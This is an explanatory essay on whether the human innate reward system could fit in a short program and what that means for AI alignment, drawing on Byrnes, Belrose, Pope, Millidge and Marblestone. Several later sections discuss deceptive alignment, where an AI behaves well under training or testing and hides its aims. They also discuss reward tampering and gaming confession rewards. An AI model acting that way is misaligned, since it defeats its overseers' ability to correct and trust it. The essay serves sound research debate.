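# Whether the human innate reward system could be written as a short program, and what that means for AI alignment

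## Innate rewards, learned values and what counts as a short program

The human innate reward system is the brain machinery that makes some experiences feel good and others feel bad before any teaching. A newborn dislikes pain and, when hungry, likes milk. On many accounts, company, approval and another person's happiness can also be innately rewarding. Adults learn to want many other things, such as a promotion, a tidy garden or a fair trial for a stranger, and innate rewards drive much of that learning.

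Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, suspect that the human innate reward system would fit in a short computer program. Some of them think this makes alignment look easy, because if evolution produced kindness from a few simple rewards, engineers should be able to do the same. Others think that a small piece of code, which nobody has found, determines whether a mind is kind, and that an AI without it would have no reason to care about anyone. Other researchers doubt that any short program would be enough.

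The dispute uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and is hard to follow without knowing how reward differs from value.

### Reward and value in a chess program

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation s. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, the value of s is their expected sum, V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … | s]. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, and the program learns the value function from experience.

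AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how much a reward function and the values learned from it can differ in size. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its entire reward function for chess: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero got no reward for capturing a queen or sheltering its king. It started with the rules of the game and a neural network full of random numbers, then played 44 million training games against itself.

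For each position s the network outputs a set of move probabilities, p, and one number, v, which estimates the final result. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, so the first term penalises wrong estimates of who will win. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards π, the probabilities AlphaZero assigns to moves after searching ahead. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The reward enters the formula directly only as z. After nine hours of this training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine with a hand-designed evaluation of positions, and lost none.

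By then, the network had learned something complex. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a simple linear formula could read each of a hundred or more human chess concepts off the network's internal activity. It could for many of them, including whether the opponent was threatening mate. From the tenth layer onwards, after 64,000 training steps, such a formula accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Early in training, the count of pieces on each side was the strongest predictor of AlphaZero's value estimates, while king safety and mobility became important only later. McGrath and colleagues warn that these tests find correlations and cannot prove that the network uses the concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that some of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside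 human chess, and describes new concepts extracted from the network, which four of the world's top grandmasters then studied.

The dimensions of the network that McGrath and colleagues describe imply more than 20 million adjustable weights. The reward function has three cases.

### The same distinction in people

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies this distinction to the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026. Innate drives, which other writers call primary rewards, serve as the reward function. Genes could not specify an explicit goal such as getting out of debt, because each person has to learn the concept of debt. Byrnes holds that such goals develop through a long interaction between innate drives and learned content. He uses the term "altruism-related" drive for whatever innate circuitry makes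 people sometimes find altruistic acts rewarding, which need not match the dictionary definition of altruism.

Adult human values can therefore be complex even if the innate reward function is simple. Those values come from decades of learning, and the reward function is only one input to that learning. The others are the learning algorithm and the world, which for a person includes a language, a family and a set of institutions. Chess shows that a tiny reward function can lead to an enormous amount of learned judgement, but not that the human reward function is tiny. Even a short program can be hard to find, as a short password can be hard to guess.

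The comparison is limited because AlphaZero receives one kind of reward, once per game, while people receive many kinds throughout the day, in amounts that depend on the state of the body. Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that the brain has many specialised training signals built by evolution. In the magazine Asterisk, he explains that a reward for survival or reproduction alone would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding. Another difference is that AlphaZero's value function is designed to estimate future reward, while it is less clear that an adult's values estimate anything. People sometimes act on principle even when doing so makes them less comfortable. One of the main disputes is how far such values still depend on innate reward.

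### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes goes further and assigns the two roles to different parts of the brain. His Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up over 90% of the human brain by volume. He holds that these areas "learn from scratch", meaning that their adjustable connections start out random and their early output is useless to the animal, although their wiring plan and learning rules are innate. His Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain. He says the genome builds specific reactions into this subsystem, such as how to vomit and when to get goosebumps, along with the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

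Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse, which runs away from an expanding dark shape overhead because such a shape is often a bird of prey. The genome cannot connect the running circuit to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent expanding shapes, since those neurons come to represent them only through learning and may differ from one mouse to the next. Instead, a separate visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, detects the shape. The same obstacle makes social rewards puzzling, because a fixed circuit has no built-in connection to a learned concept such as "friend" or "colleague".

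Byrnes uses the picture to explain that humans learn human things and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their rewards differ, even though the cortex of each runs a broadly similar algorithm. He compares this with machine learning, where one algorithm can master chess or Go. AlphaZero is an example. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a single design learned Go, chess and shogi, yet a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. But the game changes along with the reward, just as squirrels and humans differ in body and habitat as well as in their drives, so the comparison illustrates what a reward can do but doesn't measure how much of the difference the reward explains.

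Byrnes admits that his theory resembles the "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made popular in the 1960s and 1970s, but he calls the older theory rubbish. In that theory, the brain has three layers, added one after another in evolution: a reptilian core, then an emotional "limbic system", then a rational neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had the precursors of all three. Byrnes thinks that early vertebrates had a simple learner and a simple steering system side by side, and that both grew more elaborate. He doesn't claim that either is older or more primitive. MacLean put the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus together in the limbic system, whereas Byrnes groups the amygdala and hippocampus with the cortex, as learners, and the hypothalamus with the brainstem.

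This picture is still a proposal, not settled anatomy. Byrnes points out that the telencephalon, a region that largely overlaps with his Learning Subsystem, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large learner, but they don't test whether the learner starts out random or whether the rewards come from where he says they do. Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory and sees support for it in the distribution of cell types across the brain, but he describes it as "far from validated in its details". He also notes that the steering areas keep some capacity to rewire throughout life, so they are fixed only to a degree.

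### A toy hunger rule

Hunger is a good drive to write as code because biologists have studied it closely. The following is pseudocode, a program written for human readers that leaves out the details of any machine or neuron. It is far simpler than the biology.

```
repeat all day:
    shortage = energy_target - energy_stores()
    if shortage > 0:
        send_hunger_signal(shortage)
        lower(fertility, growth, pain_sensitivity)
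        if tastes_like_food() or calories_in_gut():
            send_reward(shortage)
```

The rule compares the body's energy stores with a target. If the stores are low, it produces a feeling of hunger, holds back functions that can wait, dulls pain, and gives a reward when food arrives. The hungrier the animal, the larger the reward. The seven lines don't mention bread, wages or restaurants, which a person learns about because they have led to food in the past.

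Real hunger is more complicated. Much of it depends on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive an animal to eat. According to *The neurons that make us feel hangry*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, the sight or smell of food quiets these cells only briefly, and calories in the gut quiet them more reliably. When researchers fed mice a sweet gel without calories, the cells' activity fell at first, but the effect shrank as the mice learned that the gel did not nourish them. So what an animal learns affects the innate rule, and `tastes_like_food()` is not a fixed test.

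Hunger also competes with other drives. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, reports that activating AgRP neurons makes even well-fed mice eat and sometimes overrides fear, thirst and social needs. The toy program has no line for this competition. Rockefeller University's *Newly discovered neurons change our understanding of how the brain handles hunger* describes another cell type involved in hunger, BNC2 neurons (named after a gene), which respond rapidly to food cues and inhibit the AgRP neurons. Biologists are still finding components of the drive they know best, so any line count for the less familiar drives can only be a rough guess.

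### Why a line count needs three decisions

Even if we understood the biology perfectly, the number of lines needed to write the reward system as a program would depend on what the program covers, which operations are already built in, and whether the learner is included.

The toy program covers one drive, and its fifth line, which lowers fertility and growth, isn't a reward function because it doesn't teach the animal anything. That line belongs in the count only if we include everything the hypothalamus does, which would also mean including code for fever, thirst and puberty. Byrnes guesses that the hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines, and the brainstem would add more. Someone who only wants to make an AI kind might count just the social drives. That program could be much shorter, but it may not work without other parts of the system. For example, in Byrnes's theory of laughter,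 as Marblestone describes it, an innate circuit triggers laughter when it detects signs of mild danger and no serious threat. The laughter rule therefore needs a danger detector, which a list of purely social drives would omit.

A program's primitives are the operations it uses without spelling them out. `calories_in_gut()` is one line in the toy program, but in an animal it stands for sensors in the gut and a pathway from there to the brain. "Detect a face" can also be one line if an engineer downloads a face detector, although that line calls a neural network with a great many weights. A biologist who wants to know how much evolution had to put into the genome has to count the whole detector. AlphaZero's three-case reward also depends on primitives, because something has to recognise checkmate and the various kinds of draw. Silver and colleagues supplied this recognition as part of the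 rules of the game.

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language. Mathematicians have shown that changing the language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. That amount is the length of a translator from one language to the other. It hardly matters for a very long program, but the translator might be longer than a program of a few hundred lines.

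The remaining choice is whether to count the learning algorithm. `send_reward(shortage)` changes nothing unless a learner receives the reward and adjusts to it. AlphaZero's learner includes the layout of the network, the search procedure and the training formula, all of which take far more code than a reward with three possible results. An engineer who already has a good learner and only wants to know what reward to give it can reasonably leave the learner out. But the same reward might produce different values in a different learner, and then a short reward function wouldn't be enough to specify the values. The reward system and the learner are also hard to separate in the brain. Byrnes suspects that the Steering Subsystem helps set up the Learning Subsystem by sending particular signals to particular areas, and it isn't obvious whether to count that setup as part of the reward system or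 the learner.

The millions of weights in AlphaZero and the connections a person forms over a lifetime don't count under any of these conventions. Both are learned, and nobody who calls the innate reward function short means to include them.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward function down, whether in seven lines or in seven million. Developers of AI systems then train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the scores to fit their choices. In the version that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that people prefer output y₁ to output y₂ for an input x is

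P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model to train an AI system. Developers collect the comparisons, train the reward model on them, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further safeguard, a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves further from what it was before this last stage of training.

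A reward model plays the same role in training as AlphaZero's three-case rule, but it is a large learned network rather than a short program. Its training data come from adults who compare outputs. Their comparisons reflect considered preferences, which are learned values in the sense used here and only indirectly a product of innate rewards.

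## The view that innate reward is simple and alignment is therefore easier

In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose cited the human reward system as evidence that alignment is easier than many people fear. Her essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed calls to halt the development of more powerful AI. She argued in part that developers can shape an AI far more precisely than parents can shape a child, and that even the brain's cruder methods give people fairly dependable motives.

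### Belrose's white-box argument

Belrose calls the brain a black box, because parents and teachers can't see most of what happens inside it or change its connections directly. They set examples, reward and punish, and the child may still do the opposite. An artificial neural network is a white box in her sense, since its developers can read and change every number in it. The standard training method, gradient descent, uses this access. If L(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ performs, each training step makes the change

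θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. Belrose thinks that an AI could hardly hide a plot from this process, because training favours simple solutions and a secret plot does nothing to improve the score.

The term "white box" caused some confusion because it seems to imply that researchers understand what goes on inside the network. Quintin Pope, who wrote a later essay with Belrose, rejected that reading in a comment on *Quick Takes on "AI Is Easy to Control"*. He said the point is that a training method controls a system better when it can act on the system's internals, even if the person using the method has no idea how the system works.

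Belrose counts the innate reward system as a natural example of a crude white-box method, because it changes an animal's neural connections directly, by simple rules. She writes that in people it reliably produces empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. She grants that the reward signals behind these motives are easy to trick, but they must be simple enough for the genome to encode. She takes this to suggest that "at least human-level general AI could be aligned using similarly simple reward functions".

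This claim is fairly cautious, because Belrose doesn't say that anyone knows which rewards produce empathy, and the example covers only minds of roughly human ability. She thinks people are aligned with the values that their reward system predictably produces in their environment, not with evolution, which would mean wanting as many descendants as possible. She says an anthropologist 100,000 years ago could have predicted that empathy, parental feeling and revenge would last.

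But the anthropologist would have had adults to observe. Predicting that familiar motives will persist is easier than predicting what a mind trained on an untried reward function will want, which is what an engineer has to do. Belrose's answer is that developers can experiment by training a system, seeing what it values and correcting the rewards. That is reasonable as long as they can see the mistakes and survive them. The list also includes revenge, which supports her claim that simple rewards produce predictable motives but shows that a predictable motive can still be bad.

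Belrose writes that for AI systems, "we are the innate reward system". She points out that developers already use learned reward functions, such as the reward models in RLHF, that are far too large to fit in the genome, so developers may have an advantage over biology. She is less confident in a footnote to a revised version of the essay, where she allows that the brain may also learn, within a lifetime, what to reward, which would make the two roughly equal. If so, an engineer who copied only the innate part would still have to reproduce the learning that completes it.

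### Simple circuits in Pope's account

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Pope explained how simple rewards could lead to adult values. He said that most human cognition comes from learning to predict sensory input, much as a language model learns to predict text. A smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs this knowledge towards useful ends. The genome specifies very simple reward circuits that respond to sensory experiences such as a sweet taste. Whatever regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding too, so a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat comes to like the sound.

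Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, developed this idea into shard theory, which describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so they come more readily in similar situations. A fixed circuit that responds to smiles could therefore help someone come to value friendship, even though the genome contains no description of friendship.

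Pope thinks people are born with some innate tendencies. For example, he expects infants to have an innate tendency to look at faces, which affects what they learn about and so, indirectly, what they come to value. He also discusses an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a sprayer that squirted very salty water into their mouths. When researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, they went straight back to the sprayer, even though it had never given them anything pleasant.

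Pope and Byrnes both propose that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt. The predictor learns during life which objects signal salt, and a fixed rule makes those objects attractive when the body runs short of it. The rule could be one line of code, but it also needs a sensor for the body's salt level, a predictor, and a way to attach value to a learned object. Pope's explanation therefore requires more innate machinery than "very simple reward circuits" suggests.

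Filan also asked how a few rewards for sugar and smiles could explain why identical twins raised apart often have similar preferences, and even similar religious habits. Pope's default guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each, and he thinks that genes act mainly through rewards. On this view, someone whose circuits reward sugar strongly will probably grow up to like sweets, and someone who finds awe especially rewarding may be drawn to religion, even if no gene is specifically for churchgoing.

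This shows how a short genetic program could have wide effects, and it implies that the program's details matter. If small inherited differences in reward shift people's tastes and perhaps their religious lives, an AI developer can't assume that a rough imitation of human rewards would give the same result as the original.

Pope proposes to imitate the way people form values as closely as possible. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible details more accurately than a human copyist does, but it has no brushwork, whereas the copyist reproduces some of the original's brushwork without being told that it matters. Similarly, an AI that forms values as people do might acquire parts of human morality that nobody thought to specify. This is a reason to find out how people's rewards work, but it doesn't support the idea that almost any simple reward would be enough.

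In *AI Is Easy to Control*, Pope and Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, excluding deliberate misuse. They also argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Their confidence depends less on the length of the innate program than on developers' control over training. Developers choose an AI's data and rewards, and can restore a saved copy after a failed experiment. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) agrees that human innate reward is probably simple but objects that nobody knows what it is.

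### Values built on crude rewards

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, attributes even more to learning. His essay *Empathy as a Natural Consequence of Learnt Reward Models*, published by the AI company Conjecture, notes that the brain's primary rewards amount to a few signals, perhaps only one, while its model of the world represents each situation with an enormous number of variables. To plan ahead, the brain has to learn which states of that model lead to reward. Millidge argues that empathy is a side effect of this learning.

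A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose the brain represents a situation as a list of numbers, h, and estimates reward by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding the results: r̂(h) = w · h. A brain that has learned from its own injuries will give a low score to "I am hurt". The representation of "she is hurt" has many of the same numbers, so it also gets a fairly low score, and another person's pain feels bad even without a genetic rule about other people. Millidge adds that evolution can strengthen this response or restrict it, for example by excluding rivals and outsiders.

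A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objects that learning should also remove the effect. Suppose eating chocolate is the only reward. At first, seeing someone else eat chocolate might lead the brain to expect a reward. When none arrives, the prediction error adjusts the weights. After repeated errors, the brain should distinguish "I am eating" from "she is eating" and stop responding to the second. Adults do feel empathy, so something must prevent this correction or provide a real reward when another person is happy. Either would be an additional innate mechanism, and it might be the one that matters most for alignment.

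Millidge extends the same approach to human values in general. He thinks they exist mainly as concepts learned through language and culture and linked to one another in the cortex. People care about justice, for example, although no sensor detects it. A drive for status provides primary reward, but a society's ideas determine what earns status, so the same drive can lead one person to become a monk and another a banker. Millidge accepts that innate rewards shape adult values significantly, and says the question is how much.

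Millidge draws a different conclusion for AI than Pope does. He thinks that many dangerous human traits, such as the pursuit of power, come from innate drives, and he would prefer to leave those drives out of an AI where possible. Being humanlike would not be enough to make an AI safe, in his view, because people themselves are not well enough aligned. He hopes instead that a system trained on human language will learn human moral concepts and that developers can direct it towards those concepts.

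Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, is at the simple end of the range. He describes the brain as a universal learning machine, with little innate content beyond its learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits. He also gives a large role to empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence its own future. Researchers commonly define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

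where I measures how much the agent's actions, A, determine the later state, S′, starting from state s. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a cell has low empowerment, and one with money and an open door has more. The formula doesn't mention food or friends, but empowerment helps with getting either. Cannell proposes that an AI which increased people's empowerment, rather than its own, would let them pursue their own values without a programmer having to list them.

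The formula is short, but an AI would still need a way to identify people and work out which futures are open to them. People also want things besides options, including commitments that reduce their options. If human values were close to those of any capable learner, people would not need special circuits for altruism or anger at injustice. Yet it seems quite possible to build a capable learner with neither motive.

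### From a simple reward to a low risk of deception

One of the greatest worries in alignment is that an AI might come to want something its developers didn't intend, realise that they would correct it if they knew, and behave well until it no longer has to. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Noosphere89, a pseudonymous commenter on Byrnes's post, argues that the simplicity of human reward makes it unlikely. The argument has four steps:

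1. The human innate reward system is simple.
2. Most of what looks innate in human values, including most prosocial motives, is learned.
3. Many other reward functions would therefore produce roughly human values too.
4. A simple target is easy to learn, so training will probably instil it before it instils a deceptive alternative.

Even if the first step is right, the second doesn't follow from it. A short rule can control everything a learner acquires. If someone reversed the signs of AlphaZero's reward, the same learner would become an expert at losing. So the amount of content that comes from learning is weak evidence of how much the result depends on the reward. Noosphere89 accepts the example but considers it unrepresentative, and expects brains and brain-like AI to tolerate smaller changes to the reward.

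That reply bears on the third step, which is the weakest in the argument. People differ in their innate rewards, and most still grow up with recognisable human values, which suggests that small changes are tolerable. But these people also share nearly all their genes, a human body and an upbringing among other humans, so their example is not evidence about reward functions that differ more. One working 500-line program is also not evidence that most programs of that length would work.

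Other species, whose innate rewards may be about as simple as ours, give some idea of what values develop when those rewards differ more from human ones. Asterisk describes young birds whose reward signals help them to imprint on their parents, and suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Neither animal cares about justice, although their smaller brains and lack of language could explain part of this.

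Supporters of the third step have a better argument based on how evolution works. Evolution makes random changes without foresight, so it is unlikely to produce a reward function that works only if every detail is exact. If it produced one that makes people kind, a fairly wide range of functions may do the same. But evolution also had millions of years to discard failures, and it tested each change in animals that lived in groups and raised their young. A range wide enough for evolution might still be too narrow for a developer with a few attempts and a very different learner.

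The third step is also hard to reconcile with Belrose's original argument. She treats innate reward as a powerful tool because it reliably gives people particular motives. If many different rewards would have produced the same motives, then language, culture or the structure of the learner must mostly explain those motives, and the human case is weaker evidence that reward is a good means of control.

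The fourth step depends on how training chooses between solutions that fit the data. Noosphere89 estimates that an aligned solution and a deceptive one differ in complexity by at most about 1,000 bits, or 1,000 lines of code, so that a small amount of data would be enough to separate them. Suppose that the shortest descriptions of the two solutions take K_A and K_D bits, and that each extra bit halves a solution's initial probability. After training on data D, the odds in favour of the aligned solution are

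2^(K_D − K_A) × P(D | aligned) / P(D | deceptive).

If the deceptive solution is 20 bits shorter, the initial odds favour it by about a million to one. Suppose the developers then make observations that the aligned solution predicts with certainty and the deceptive one predicts only half the time. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of the aligned solution, so 20 of them make the two solutions equally likely. A gap of 1,000 bits would need only 1,000 observations, which is very few by the standards of AI training.

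A deceptive AI behaves well during training, so the aligned and deceptive solutions predict the same data. The second factor then equals 1, and no amount of such data favours either solution. Developers would need observations that a deceptive AI can't fake, or an aligned solution that is simpler from the start. A short reward function doesn't guarantee a simpler aligned solution, because K_A measures the trained system, which can be vastly larger than the rule that trained it, as with AlphaZero's network.

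Pope has a separate reason to expect the aligned solution to be simpler. A deceptive network has to start from its own goal, work out that good behaviour serves that goal, and then behave well. An honest network can skip the first two stages. Pope argues that training favours short chains of computation because more settings of a network's weights implement them. This gives honesty some advantage when good behaviour is easy to compute. The advantage may shrink in systems that reason at length before they act, since the extra stages then add little to the total computation.

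Alignment could also be easier if an AI acquires good motives before it understands enough to deceive anyone, but those motives would have to last. *Quick Takes on "AI Is Easy to Control"* predicts that an AI will easily learn what people want but will come to care about something that matches it only in familiar conditions. The post compares this to people, who understand how reproduction and nutrition work but still use birth control and eat ice cream, because their motives matched what evolution selected for only in past conditions.

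A simple reward may also be easy to cheat. A commenter on *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* notes that pure reinforcement learning succeeded in games such as chess partly because their rewards are hard to cheat. AlphaZero can get its +1 only by winning. Belrose herself describes human reward signals as easy to trick, and people trick theirs with sweeteners and drugs. If an AI had similar rewards and was better able to interfere with them, the first simple thing it learned to want might be the reward signal itself.

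## The view that the program is short, unknown and indispensable

Steven Byrnes agrees with the optimists that human innate reward is fairly simple, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the part behind compassion and norm-following might take only hundreds of lines of code, but that nobody knows what those lines are. He warns in his late 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a powerful AI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people, including those who built it, live or die.

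A short program can still be very hard to find. If it has 300 lines and each line involves ten yes-or-no choices, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, a number with more than 900 digits, so nobody could try them all. Evolution didn't have to, because it kept useful changes and built on them. Researchers can't work out the program just from knowing its length, so they need other clues, which they can look for in the brain.

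### Estimates of the program's length

Byrnes has given several figures for different parts of the system, the highest in a comment on Pope's interview with Filan. He objected to Pope's description of the reward circuits as "very simple" and guessed that they might amount to tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode. He wrote that this is simple compared with a trained network of a billion weights, but very complicated compared with any reward function in a reinforcement learning paper.

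In the December 2025 podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested another figure, a thousand lines of Python, while trying to explain how a genome as small as ours could specify an intelligent brain. If evolution's main discovery was a set of reward functions, he said, each might take one line, and the whole set would need very little space.

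| Date | Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Byrnes | A few thousand lines, with low confidence | The whole human hypothalamus, including functions that aren't rewards |
| 2023 | Byrnes | Tens of thousands | All the reward circuits |
| About 2023–24 | Byrnes | Maybe hundreds | The part behind compassion, norm-following and similar motives |
| By early 2025 | Byrnes | Dozens to hundreds | The whole innate reward function, supposed for the sake of argument |
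| December 2025 | Patel | A thousand | The brain's reward functions, at one line each |

Most of these figures come from forum posts and comments, and some of the dates are approximate. All of the figures are guesses, since nobody has written the program.

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different amounts of the system. The social part is a small piece of the whole, so "hundreds" and "tens of thousands" of lines could both be right, and social rewards would then make up roughly 1% of the code. The hypothalamus is also only one part of the Steering Subsystem, so its few thousand lines are compatible with a total in the tens of thousands if most of the rest is in the brainstem, which has its own machinery for detecting faces and threats.

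Byrnes's figures of "tens of thousands" and "dozens to hundreds" look like a change of mind, because both describe the whole reward system and they differ by a factor of at least ten. But he introduced the lower figure with "let's say", in reply to someone who was already assuming a very short program, so he may only have been granting the assumption.

He may also have meant only the rule for overall reward, which could be much shorter than the circuits that produce all of the Steering Subsystem's training signals. In his theory, as Asterisk describes it, the subsystem sends out perhaps hundreds to thousands of different signals, many of them for reactions such as goosebumps or crying. But dozens of lines still seem too few to cover pain, hunger, thirst, curiosity and several social drives, unless the program can use complicated detectors as primitives.

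The same is true of Patel's thousand lines. His guest, Adam Marblestone, agreed that a reward system could be compact. But when Patel pointed out that a spider reflex and a love circuit would both have to connect to an innate visual system, Marblestone conceded that it was "still complicated".

### A newborn with different rewards

Byrnes made his main argument to Noosphere89, who had claimed that simple innate rewards make deceptive AI unlikely. He first pointed out that AlphaZero would have had completely different preferences if its programmers had reversed the signs of its three-case reward.

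In people, Byrnes supposed, the innate reward function is fairly simple, while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits of detail. If someone could change a newborn's innate reward function, the child would grow into an adult with wildly different preferences. So anyone who builds an AI that learns as the brain does has to get the reward function right. Byrnes asked Noosphere89 to write down the one to use, or, if the AI was supposed to learn it, to explain which algorithm would do so and how.

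Nobody has altered a newborn's rewards in this way, so the conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with AlphaZero. Reversing the signs is also an extreme change. A milder one would be to alter d, the reward for a draw, which AlphaZero's programmers set at 0. The value of a move is

V = P(win) − P(loss) + d × P(draw).

Suppose a bold move leads to a win 45% of the time, a draw 20% and a loss 35%, while a cautious move leads to a win 10% of the time, a draw 85% and a loss 5%. With d = 0, the bold move is worth 0.10 and the cautious one 0.05. With d = 0.5, the bold move is worth 0.20 and the cautious one 0.475, so the program would choose the cautious move. Its style of chess would change, but it would still learn to protect its king and to give checkmate. But if every result earned the same reward, the reward would not train it to do either.

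The effect of a change therefore depends on what changes, and Byrnes is worried about something closer to the last case. If a company rewards an AI for profit or for finished tasks, the reward function contains nothing about other people's welfare unless someone adds it, so it differs from the human one by more than a small error. Even if minds tolerate small errors in their rewards, that helps only a developer whose function is already close to the right one.

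### Noosphere89's replies

Noosphere89 thinks the sign flip is unrepresentative and denies that the innate reward function is critical to human prosocial behaviour. If people learn most of their social motives, an AI could learn them too.

Noosphere89 at first declined to write down a reward function, saying that the argument only required a simple one to exist and that people such as Belrose could work out the details. But the argument also assumes that training will instil good values before deceptive ones. That requires developers to train the AI on a reward that leads to good values, which they can't do if nobody knows the function.

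A later reply gives a more specific plan, in which developers would train a reward model on labelled data, including much synthetic text in which an AI behaves well even when people behave badly. Early in training, before the AI can deceive them, they would also add situations that lead it to reveal any misalignment. Noosphere89 argues that the data matter more than the learning algorithm. On this view, someone who fully controlled a sociopath's experiences could give that person much better values, and governments could brainwash people into almost any morality if they could control people's data and rewards as developers control a neural network's.

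Nobody has ever had that much control over a person, so both examples are conjectures. The second assumes control over people's rewards as well as their data, so it is weak evidence that data matter more than reward.

Byrnes says the plan might make sense for a language model but not for a brain-like AI, because the reward model would score the AI's actions without information about its motives. If confessing to a plot earns a reward, the AI will learn to confess whether or not there was a plot. If developers reward only confessions that come with proof, the AI may keep misbehaving so that it has something to confess, and hide its other misbehaviour.

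Noosphere89 also borrows Millidge's argument that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of human values should carry over to new situations better than its ability to act does. Byrnes thinks this doesn't address his concern, which is that an AI might scheme even in the environment where developers test it. Such an AI might understand human values perfectly well.

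Their underlying disagreement is over how much a reward function can differ from the human one before kindness disappears. Neither offers a measurement of this, and we can't get one from a chess program.

### Marblestone's many training signals

Marblestone runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team. He shares Byrnes's view that AI researchers have neglected the signals that train a mind, but is mainly interested in how people learn so much from so little experience.

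The designer of a neural network chooses its architecture, its learning algorithm and its loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Marblestone told Patel that machine learning researchers tend to like mathematically simple loss functions. A language model's main loss, for example, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so the loss is larger when that probability is lower.

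Marblestone suspects that evolution did nearly the opposite. It may have used a fairly general learner in the cortex and built a lot of complexity into the losses, with different ones for different brain areas, switched on at different stages of development. He compares this to "a lot of Python code" that produces a curriculum. One simple way to write the idea is

L(t) = g₁(t)L₁ + g₂(t)L₂ + … + gₙ(t)Lₙ,

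where each L measures the error at one task and each g sets how much that task matters at age t. A task for an infant might be to keep its eyes on a face. In the brain, each term might train a separate area, so adding them up is a simplification. A language model in the first stage of its training has only one term, with the same weight throughout.

Songbirds give a well-studied example of such a signal. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the tutor's version or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song as learned.

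The innate instruction could be as short as "sound like your tutor, except when courting". But the bird also needs a memory of the song and a way to compare sounds, and neither is easy to write in one line. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This is good evidence that a brain can use many separate training signals, although human kindness might still depend on only a few.

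If Marblestone is right, AI companies have a commercial reason to study these signals, because better ones could make an AI learn faster. They might then copy the signals that help it learn and ignore the ones that make people kind. In Asterisk, Marblestone hopes that brain research will help with alignment but warns against overselling it. Even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a machine far more intelligent than a person. Testing Byrnes's theory would probably also require large brain-mapping projects, which would take years.

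### The call for reward function design

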